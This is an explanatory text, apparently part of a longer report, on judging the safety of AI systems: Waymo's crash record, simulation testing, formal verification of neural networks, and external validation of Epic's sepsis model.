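As Koopman and Widen noted, the human average includes drunk drivers and older cars, so it is an easier standard than a sober driver in a modern car. The age of the car seems to matter little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest generation of cars. Sobriety is harder to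 allow for because nobody records how many miles sober people drive. But even if sober, attentive drivers had half the average injury crash rate, the table would still imply a reduction of about 64%. Waymo argues that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring its effect on current road safety.

The mix of roads limits the result more. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human figures come from the same areas, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but it applies only there. None of the cities gets much snow, and the weighting doesn't account for the time of day. Waymo leaves out freeways because it has driven few miles on them, so the table contains no evidence about the construction-zone fault that led to a recall. Waymo's cars also travel empty between rides, when they have no occupants who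 could be injured. The company replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by just as much as injury crashes.

Waymo has still driven too few miles to judge its death rate, as the company accepts. When it was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average US driver. Faster growth has shortened that time, and 271 million miles is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum. But the record includes at least one fatal crash, in January 2025, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo could hardly have prevented this, but the human figures include blameless drivers too. Even if that were the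 only death, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be 4.7 / 271 million, or about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the national rate. Waymo points to the fall in serious injuries, a category that includes deaths. The fall is encouraging, but using it to judge deaths is again an argument from less serious events, and it rests on three crashes.

The last objection is that the table combines many software versions, some of them long retired. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown, and that splitting the data by version would leave too little for each. An earlier edition, with data to December 2025, allows a rough check. In the roughly 100 million miles added since then, the fleet had about 61 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 358. That is 83% fewer, so the newer software does not seem to be worse on this measure. The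 count of serious crashes stayed at three, but it could still rise because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

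## Searching for rare failures in simulation

Road driving is too slow to reveal rare failures before release, so developers also look for them in simulation, where a car can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone. Simulating ordinary traffic would waste most of the effort because almost nothing goes wrong in it. Testers therefore focus the simulation on situations where failures are more likely. If they also want to estimate a failure rate, they have to correct for the bias this introduces.

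### From an event to a permanent test

A typical simulation test goes like this:

1. The tester picks a scene, either from a recorded event such as a near miss or from the hazard list, which may include situations no car has met yet.
2. The tester varies its parameters, such as the speed of the traffic, the position of a pedestrian or the amount of rain.
3. The simulator runs the car's software, ideally all of it. As Zheng and colleagues point out, good results for one model do not show that the integrated system behaves correctly.
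4. A program scores each run by, for example, whether the car hit anything and how close it came.
5. Every failure joins a permanent set of tests for later versions.

The road users in recorded scenes do not react to the car being tested. If the new software brakes earlier than the original car did, a van recorded behind it may drive straight through the simulated car. Testers can replace the recorded van with one controlled by a model of a driver, but the result then depends on that model.

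Scoring also needs a standard, because some collisions are unavoidable. In its collision avoidance testing, Waymo compares its software with a model of an attentive human driver in the same situation. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) uses this method as an example of how Waymo assembles evidence for a release.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on 14 basic skills. For a car that cuts in, they took 11,701 examples from recorded driving and varied the gap and the relative speed. They calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake in each case and compared this with how hard people brake. They then left out the trivial cases and those beyond human ability. Each remaining case ran three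 times, and a single collision in any run meant that the software failed the skill. It passed six of the 14. Five of the results were:

| Situation | Test cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 36 | 0% |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Tested car turns left across traffic | 91 | 2.6% |
| Another car merges into a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% |

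The simulator gave the software the true position of everything around the car, including the pedestrians it hit. The collisions therefore point to faults in prediction or planning, and the test could not have found a fault in perception.

The testers deliberately chose more of the dangerous cases, so the percentages are not crash rates. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator, argues more generally that a set of predefined scenarios cannot give a real-world crash rate, because the scenarios do not occur in the same proportions as in traffic.

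### Finding the likeliest path to a collision

Failures found in simulation are more useful if they could plausibly happen. A tester can make almost any system fail by inventing an extreme event, such as an oncoming car that swerves across at the last moment. *Adaptive stress testing* instead looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to get a higher score.

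*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, the collision-avoidance adviser designed to replace TCAS on large aircraft. The adviser uses precomputed tables rather than a neural network, but the method needs no knowledge of a system's inner workings, so it could test either. The algorithm controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no advice to follow. It earned a bonus if two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Otherwise, it lost more points the farther apart they stayed. It also lost points for unlikely manoeuvres, so a near collision that needed one unlikely turn scored higher than one that needed three.

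The algorithm found a near collision in 18 of 100 searches with two aircraft. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the pilots took to respond, so the aircraft told to climb started from below the other. With three aircraft, the algorithm found 25 near collisions in 100 searches. Some happened because the aircraft exchanged conflicting messages in pairs, and all three ended up with the same instruction and closed in on each other. The designers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

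The 18% does not measure how often the adviser fails. In nearly six million randomly generated encounters, a later prototype had a near collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because either no path from that starting point leads to a collision or the algorithm missed a path that does.

The method can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting points for encounters in which ACAS Xa failed and TCAS did not, and found 28 near collisions. When they searched for encounters in which TCAS failed and ACAS Xa did not, they found 39. ACAS Xa, the newer system, was safer overall, but it sometimes failed where TCAS succeeded because it gave advice later. A car developer could use the same approach to look for situations that an update has made worse.

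### Making rare conditions common

Estimating a failure rate takes a different method. If one encounter in a billion ended in a near collision, testers would have to simulate billions of random encounters to measure the rate, as Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) note in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. *Importance sampling* needs fewer simulations because it makes dangerous conditions more common, then gives those results less weight to compensate.

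Suppose that a lorry hides the cones until late in one of every 1,000 closed lanes. The car enters the closed lane in 10% of those cases and never otherwise, so its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. (These figures are invented.)

- In 10,000 random simulations, the tester should expect one failure and has a 37% chance of seeing none.
- The tester instead hides the cones in half of the simulations, which gives 5,000 such runs and about 500 failures.
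- Hidden cones are now 500 times as common as on the road, so each failure counts as 1/500.
- The weighted total is 500 × 1/500 = 1 failure in 10,000 runs, which is the true rate.

This estimate would typically be within about 4% of the truth. Random sampling would need over five million runs to do as well.

The method depends on the tester guessing correctly where the danger lies. Runs with visible cones are half as common in the simulation as on the road, so each counts about double. A single unexpected failure among them would triple the estimate, to 3 in 10,000. The tester also has to know how often lorries hide cones. If they do so in one closed lane in 200, the true failure rate is five times higher, and the simulation would not reveal the mistake.

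### Training the traffic to expose failures

In busy traffic, testers can't easily specify which combinations of movements are dangerous. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to find them. The surrounding cars drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments the network makes one of them do something hazardous, such as cutting in. It does this with a known probability, so testers can reweight the crashes as in the example above.

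Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this search because nearly all driving is uneventful, which leaves the algorithm too little to learn from. Dense reinforcement learning discards the uneventful moments and trains only on the critical ones. In a preliminary experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, gives another driver running a red light as an example of a critical moment.

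In the main simulation, on a two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 tests, about 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic. After reweighting, the two crash rates agreed. To estimate the rate to within 30%, Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, a roughly 2,100-fold speed-up. They claimed a speed-up of about 100,000-fold on two test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual ones. These figures count only test runs, not the work of training the traffic.

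Several of the same researchers have since built the approach into a procedure for outside testers, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They applied it to Autoware.Universe and estimated about one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. This was an easy test of the method, since ordinary simulated traffic would also have produced crashes quickly. The method is most useful for a car that crashes as rarely as people do, which is about once in 333,000 miles by the same figures.

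The simulated traffic also exposed faults that nobody had thought to test for. At one small roundabout, the software sometimes planned a new path around an entering car and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, so prepared scenarios would probably have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

### Testing without a correct answer

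A simulator can detect a collision, but often no one has recorded the correct output for an image or a patient. *Metamorphic testing* avoids this problem by changing the input in a known way and checking whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should.

Zhou and Sun (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, tested the obstacle detector in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They added random lidar points outside the area where the software looks for obstacles, which should not make any obstacle inside that area disappear. But the software detected fewer obstacles in about 3% of scenes with only ten added points, and in about a third with 1,000. Because they compared detections with and without the added points, the researchers did not need to know how many obstacles there really were.

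In medicine, the rule might be that adding a serious illness to a patient's record must not lower their predicted risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes pneumonia models that would break this rule. The models had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals gave those patients more intensive care, but a doctor who relied on the prediction might have sent them home. Testing accuracy on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem.

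A metamorphic test detects only inconsistency, so a system that misses a pedestrian both before and after the change will pass. The rule for what should stay the same can also be wrong. Adding fog to an image should usually leave the steering unchanged, but a car that also kept its speed could be dangerous.

### How far to trust the simulator

A simulated test can miss perception failures if it gives the driving software the true positions of objects, as the Autoware tests did. A car that could not recognise cones could then pass a roadworks test. Testers could include perception by simulating camera and lidar data, but only if glare, spray and dirt affect the simulated sensors as they affect real ones.

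People are also hard to simulate accurately. Lee and colleagues optimistically assumed that pilots always obey after a fixed delay. They also left out the early traffic alerts that help pilots avoid sudden manoeuvres, so some of the failures they found are less likely in practice. For the Autoware tests, the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers had designed the traffic to reproduce real crash statistics, so a close match was to be expected. The match also isn't evidence of how people would behave around an automated car.

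The search also can't find failures that involve things missing from the simulator. Trained traffic can combine cars and roads in unexpected ways, but it can't produce a police officer directing traffic if the simulator has no police officers. Feng and colleagues varied the vehicles and the shape of the road, and left conditions such as weather for later work.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested how well simulation results matched those on a real track. They simulated a car approaching a crossing pedestrian, then repeated selected cases on a track with a real car and a dummy. When a case was safe in simulation, 93.3% of the track runs were also safe, but when it was unsafe in simulation, only 62.5% were unsafe. These percentages are rough because they could come from as few as 15 and 8 runs. They still suggest that simulation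 is a good way to choose track tests but a poor substitute for them.

Aviation engineers made similar checks. According to Katz and colleagues, the ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct its simulators. But the aircraft had to stay safely apart, so the team could not use the flights to check how accurately the simulators modeled the last moments before a collision.

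### Testing a learned driver in a learned simulator

Since 2025, developers have increasingly turned to *generative world models*, neural networks that learn from recordings to produce what a car's sensors would detect next, given what the car does. Wayve, a British company, published GAIA-2 in March 2025. Waymo announced its own model in February 2026, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Waymo's model produces both camera and lidar data, and the company's examples include a tornado, which its cars are unlikely to have recorded. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models could help make both sensor data and the behaviour of simulated people more realistic, but say more research is needed.

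The simulator may miss failures if it learned from the same recordings as the driver. If those recordings contain few freeway roadworks, the simulator may generate only familiar cone layouts that the driver can already handle. The two networks then share a blind spot, much like a main system and a backup trained on the same images. A world model can also get the physics wrong, for instance by letting a van stop in half the distance it needs, which would make a dangerous manoeuvre look safe.

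Estimating a failure rate from a world model is also hard. A tester who generates a tornado scene has no reliable figure for how often a car would meet that exact scene, so they can't reliably weight the result when calculating the rate.

These problems matter less when developers use the simulator only to find faults. They can recreate a suspicious failure on a track or in a conventional simulator, and a false alarm only wastes some of their time. They need to validate the simulator much more thoroughly before treating a clean result as evidence of safety. They could keep some real near misses out of its training data, recreate the start of each one, and check whether the same driving software brakes at the same point as it did on the road. This would test the simulator on events outside its training data, but it wouldn't work for a tornado, because there is no real drive to compare the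 simulation with.

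## Proving properties of a neural network

A simulated search that finds no collision may have missed one. A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated region, so it can show that none was missed there. Earlier certification work on aircraft collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note that even this many cannot rule out faults in a neural network, because its inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between the tested points.

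A property consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the output. For a collision-avoidance network, it might be "if the intruder is far away and slower, never advise a strong turn". An engineer has to replace "far away" and "slower" with numbers, such as at least 15 km away and at least 50 m/s slower (both figures are invented). The ACAS Xu networks give each of the five possible pieces of advice a score, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. "Never advise a strong turn" therefore means that neither strong turn ever has the lowest score.

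A program called a *verifier* then looks for an input that meets the conditions and breaks the rule. It finds one (a *counterexample*), proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network takes one number, *x*, between 0 and 1. Its two units both compute max(0, *x* − 0.5), and its output is the first unit's value minus the second's. The output is always 0, and the task is to prove that it never exceeds 0.1.

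The simplest method is *bound propagation*, which carries a range of possible values through the network:

1. *x* is between 0 and 1, so *x* − 0.5 is between −0.5 and 0.5.
2. Each unit replaces negative values with zero, so each gives a value between 0 and 0.5.
3. The output is therefore between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. An output of 0.5 would require the first unit to be 0.5, which happens only when *x* is 1, and the second to be 0, which happens only when *x* is 0.5 or less. The calculation does not account for both units receiving the same *x*.

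*Case splitting* solves the problem by treating the two sides of the bend at *x* = 0.5 separately:

- If *x* is at most 0.5, both units give 0, so the output is 0.
- If *x* is above 0.5, both units give exactly *x* − 0.5, so the output is (*x* − 0.5) − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.

The second case works only because the verifier keeps the expression *x* − 0.5. With ranges alone, it would again get −0.5 to 0.5.

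Many modern verifiers first try a method that takes less computation than splitting. They enclose each unit between two straight lines and carry the lines through the network. In this example, each unit lies below the line 0.5*x* and above the line 0.5(*x* − 0.5), so the output is at most 0.5*x* − 0.5(*x* − 0.5) = 0.25. That is half the earlier limit, but the verifier would still have to split to bring the limit below 0.1.

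Splitting can take a lot of computation because every unit that might be on either side of its bend can double the number of cases. With *n* such units, there can be 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units in one ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is *NP-complete*, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. Many networks are much easier than the worst case because bounds often show that a unit stays on one side. For instance, if *x* only ran from 0 to 0.4, both units would always give 0 and there would be nothing to split.

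A verifier can also divide the inputs. In the small network, ranges alone are enough if the verifier cuts the upper half of *x* into five slices, each 0.1 wide. Cutting each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network into ten slices gives 100,000 boxes, which a computer can handle. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so the same approach would give 10^3072 boxes.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

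Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle networks with about 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer. Reluplex extended the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, to the 45 experimental ACAS Xu networks. It lets a unit's output temporarily differ from the value its input should produce, then repairs the mismatch. It splits a unit into two cases only after five repairs. After it had split about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

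Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set level | 45 | Proved for 41, time ran out for 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (second version) | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
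| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Time ran out | – |
| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

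Another property, which turned out to be a poor requirement, stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers decided this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even if that was a turn. A verifier can therefore expose mistakes in requirements as well as in networks, but only people can decide which to change.

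Proving a few properties also leaves most of a network's behaviour unchecked. Boniol and colleagues found mismatches between the networks and their tables, but these do not contradict the proofs, because none of the ten properties requires a network to agree with its table everywhere.

### Results from the 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

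Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. These included the properties on which Reluplex had run out of time. The winner took about two seconds on many of them.

| Network | Fitted numbers | Proved | Counterexample found | Share settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 139 | 47 | 100% |
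| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 100% |

A problem counts as settled even when the tool shows that the property is false. The winning tool settled 80% of the traffic-sign problems, all by finding a small change to the image that altered the network's answer. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties.

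Size alone is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its properties allow changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers are much smaller, but they contain more complicated operations than max(0, *x*).

The shares also depend on who chose the problems and how. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the CIFAR-100 and vision-transformer problems and removed cases that a basic method could prove easily, so the results look worse than they would on ordinary images. In a separate run on six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, the winning tool settled about 95% of 60,000 properties with 1,000 seconds for each.

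A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than the winner did. ACT's answers may be correct, but the test can't confirm them because the α,β-CROWN team had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples from this set. A faulty tool that always answered "proved" would also get full marks.

### Properties for images and text

Nobody can write "is a pedestrian" as a formula over pixels, so engineers usually verify *local robustness* instead. They take an image with a known label and use a verifier to try to prove that no small change to the pixels alters the network's answer. The vision-transformer problems allow each colour value to change by up to 1/255 of its full range, which a person would not notice. Such a proof does not cover the same pedestrian in a different coat or half hidden by a van.

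A network can also be locally robust and still often be wrong. The two vision transformers classify only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly. One of the classifiers trained for verification gets 84% right, and for 66% of the images a verifier could prove that its answer was correct and stayed correct under changes of up to 2/255. These figures would be far too low for a pedestrian detector.

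One reply to the pedestrian objection is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. A benchmark in the competition joins two networks. The first generates a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance, and the second estimates the distance from the image. The property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the true distance across a range of distances and backgrounds. The joined network has only five inputs, and the winner settled 20 of 21 such problems, proving the property in eight and finding counterexamples in 12. But a proof covers only images that the first network can generate, which may not include, for example, glare on a wet road.

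Verifying text classifiers poses a similar problem. A benchmark on chatbot safety, partly based on medical questions, represents each sentence as 30 numbers. The verifier draws a box around the numbers for a sentence and its rewordings, then tries to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The winning verifier settled all 1,080 problems, proving the property in 418 and finding counterexamples in the rest. Some of the counterexamples may not matter, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs also don't cover the language model that turns the sentences into numbers.

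Zheng and colleagues suggest instead that each component come with stated assumptions and guarantees. For example, engineers could prove that a planner brakes in time whenever its distance estimate is within 2 metres of the truth, then use statistical testing to measure how often the detector is that accurate. The proof would still not cover cases where the detector missed a pedestrian completely.

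### Rounding and faulty verifiers

Most proofs assume that a network calculates with exact numbers, but computers round. Two machines can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, which matters when two scores are almost equal. Reluplex also rounds, so Katz and colleagues checked how much error had built up and corrected it when necessary, but they acknowledge this does not guarantee a correct answer.

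The competition's results on adaptive cruise control suggest that this problem occurs in practice. The winner proved 34 of 50 properties and found counterexamples to the other 16, while two other tools found counterexamples to 17. At least one property therefore received both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers penalised neither answer, probably because the scoring rules accept a counterexample if its output misses the required limit by no more than 0.0001. An engineer can guard against such cases by proving a slightly stricter property than the system needs. At least one tool, PyRAT, can also account for rounding in its proofs when it runs on an ordinary processor.

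Verifiers can have bugs. The competition's organisers marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. They marked one of the winner's answers the same way, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A false counterexample is easy to detect by running the network on it, but a false proof could lead people to deploy a dangerous network.

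The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, makes this concern more pressing. Its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It settled 3,108 problems, and none of its answers counted as wrong. That is impressive, but it is evidence from testing, and a proof is supposed to provide more assurance than testing. It would be safer if each verifier wrote out its proof so that a separate, simpler program could check it. The organisers list this as a long-term goal.

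### From the network to the moving vehicle

A network can satisfy every property on the list and still steer a vehicle into a collision, because each command changes the network's next input. *Closed-loop reachability* analyses the network together with a mathematical model of the vehicle. It calculates all the states the vehicle could reach, one time step after another.

Suppose a car is approaching a parked lorry at between 14 and 15 m/s, and the gap is between 40 and 41 metres. Bound propagation shows that the network will brake the car at between 4 and 6 m/s² for the next half-second.

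- The speed falls to between 11 and 13 m/s.
- The car covers between 6.25 and 7 metres, which leaves a gap of between 33 and 34.75 metres.

The verifier puts these ranges back into the network and repeats the calculation until the car has stopped. If the gap never reaches zero, the car cannot hit the lorry from any starting point in the original ranges.

In half a second, the range of speeds has doubled in width, and the range of gaps has grown by three quarters. Some of this growth comes from combinations of speed and distance that cannot occur. For example, the new ranges include a car 33 metres from the lorry at 11 m/s, which would have had to brake the hardest and also cover the most ground. After enough steps, these impossible combinations can include a crash, and the proof fails even though the car is safe. Verifiers reduce the problem by using shapes that preserve the links between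 speed and distance, but these take more computation.

Researchers have used this method on a learned controller for emergency braking, which Zheng and colleagues cite as a precedent, and on many other controllers in a separate competition. Engineers can also replace the network with simpler formulas. The 2026 competition included a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, and entrants had to determine whether its output stayed within a set margin of a linear formula. The winner settled all 60 problems and found that the property held in 59. Where it holds, engineers can analyse the aircraft's motion using the formula and the margin.

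Step-by-step calculation covers only a limited time. To cover unlimited time, engineers can look for a region of safe states that the system never leaves, much like the recoverable states in a Simplex design. One competition included 12 problems about networks that define such regions for control tasks with two to six state variables. The winner solved all 12 and found that the property held in six.

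The quadrotor problems in the table concern stability, meaning that the controller brings the aircraft back to its target state. Only two tools settled all 80 problems, and the next best settled nine. The quadrotor moves in only two dimensions, and a small network approximates its equations of motion. The proofs apply to that approximation, so someone still has to show that a real aircraft behaves closely enough like it, including in wind.

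### Where proof is practical today

Proof is most practical for small networks whose inputs are physical quantities such as distance, speed or glucose level. Examples include collision-avoidance advisers, simple controllers and an estimator of a part's remaining life. Collins Aerospace contributed the estimator partly because aviation authorities have to approve such functions.

These proofs are useful when software changes because they are quick to repeat. A proof covers only one set of network weights, so a retrained network needs a new one. Repeating all 186 ACAS Xu checks would take at most six hours on one machine, whereas a new version of a driverless car might need more than a year of driving to support a claim about deaths.

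A verifier could probably prove that a small network controlling an insulin pump follows a rule such as "if glucose is below 80 mg/dL and falling, give no insulin". But the proof would apply to the sensor's reading, so it would not protect the wearer if that reading were falsely high. A maximum dose doesn't require a proof about the network, because a line of ordinary code can cap the network's output.

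For a sepsis model, a useful property to prove would be that a worse value for a given vital sign never lowers the risk score. Verifiers already check similar rules for the aircraft-part estimator, which has 400 to 800 inputs, so they may also be able to check a small neural network for sepsis. A proof would extend the checks that metamorphic testing makes on sample patients to every patient in a stated range. It would not show that the model detects sepsis, because there is no formula for sepsis either.

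In a driverless car, the best candidates for proof are a braking controller, the rules that limit what a planner may do, and the simple backup controller in a Simplex design. For camera-based detection, only narrow properties such as local robustness can be proved so far. Zheng and colleagues consider it impractical to prove an entire large general-purpose model correct, and would concentrate on the parts around it that check and restrict its output.

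## Testing a medical AI before it affects care

No verifier can prove that a model detects sepsis, so developers have to test it on data from real patients. They usually do this in five stages: past records from their own site, records from other sites, a silent run on current patients, supervised use, and a randomised trial that measures patient outcomes.

### Past records

A developer typically fits the model to some patients' records and tests it on others from the same hospital. This test takes little effort, and a model that fails it is not worth pursuing. A pass is less informative than a failure, because the records also contain traces of what staff already knew or suspected, which the model can use.

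Engineers call this problem *leakage*. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, and that order is one of the model's inputs, the model can score well just by picking up the doctor's suspicion. The first version of a widely used sepsis model from Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital records software, had antibiotics among its inputs. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this choice of input among the possible reasons for that version's poor results in outside tests.

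Late labels also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a patient develops sepsis at 2 p.m., the model raises an alert at 6 p.m., and a doctor orders antibiotics at 8 p.m. If the label records the time of the order, the alert counts as two hours early, even though it came four hours after the sepsis began.

Developers may also leave out patients with incomplete records, but a hospital has to treat those patients too. They can differ from the rest in important ways. For example, someone who deteriorates soon after arrival may have no blood results yet.

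Testing the model on records from other hospitals shows whether it learned about the disease or about one hospital's practices. Another hospital may take blood at different times or see sicker patients. The 2025 review *Transforming sepsis management* warns that differences in patients, practices and data quality limit how well results carry over. But if the other hospital's labels come from the same flawed rule, the test results will contain the same error.

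### How many alerts are right

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. The chance that an alert is correct depends on both, and on how common the condition is. The table shows a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at two hospitals with 1,000 patients each.

| | 2% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
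|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 20 | 10 |
| True alerts | 16 | 8 |
| Missed cases | 4 | 2 |
| False alerts | 98 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14% | 7.5% |

At the second hospital, staff handle almost as many alerts but find half as many cases. If each alert takes a nurse ten minutes, finding one case takes about 71 minutes at the first hospital and 134 at the second. For 14% of its alerts to be real cases, as at the first hospital, the second hospital would need a specificity of about 95%.

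Overall accuracy does not show any of this. At the first hospital, the model classifies 898 of the 1,000 patients correctly, while a model that never raised an alert would classify 980 correctly.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The *AUC* is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model across 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

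Epic's sepsis prediction model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 Michigan Medicine hospitalisations in which sepsis occurred (67%), according to a summary by the NHLBI, a US government research institute. The model raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of the alerts were right, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

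In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap between the two AUC figures to how sepsis was labelled. He says Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after clinicians had acted. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

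Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team but not for ward doctors and nurses, and had skipped the tuning the model needs before use. According to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

The threshold argument is weak. Michigan's hospitals had adopted that threshold, and it was within Epic's recommended range. A higher one would have reduced false alerts but missed even more cases, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.63 because it is calculated across all thresholds. The tuning argument is stronger, since a later version that hospitals fit to their own patients has done better. The 183 patients would be a benefit, but they seem to be the same 7% of sepsis cases that the researchers cited as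 a weakness. The model raised alerts in about 6,900 hospitalisations, and only about one in 38 of those would have involved a sepsis patient whom clinicians had missed.

The first version had mixed results in tests at other hospitals, with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

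Epic released the second version in 2022. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had just switched to it. The old version kept running silently, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
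|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The thresholds show why each hospital has to test the model for itself. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a larger share of MetroHealth's alerts were correct because the model's specificity was 96% there and 83% at Michigan, so prevalence alone would not have predicted the results.

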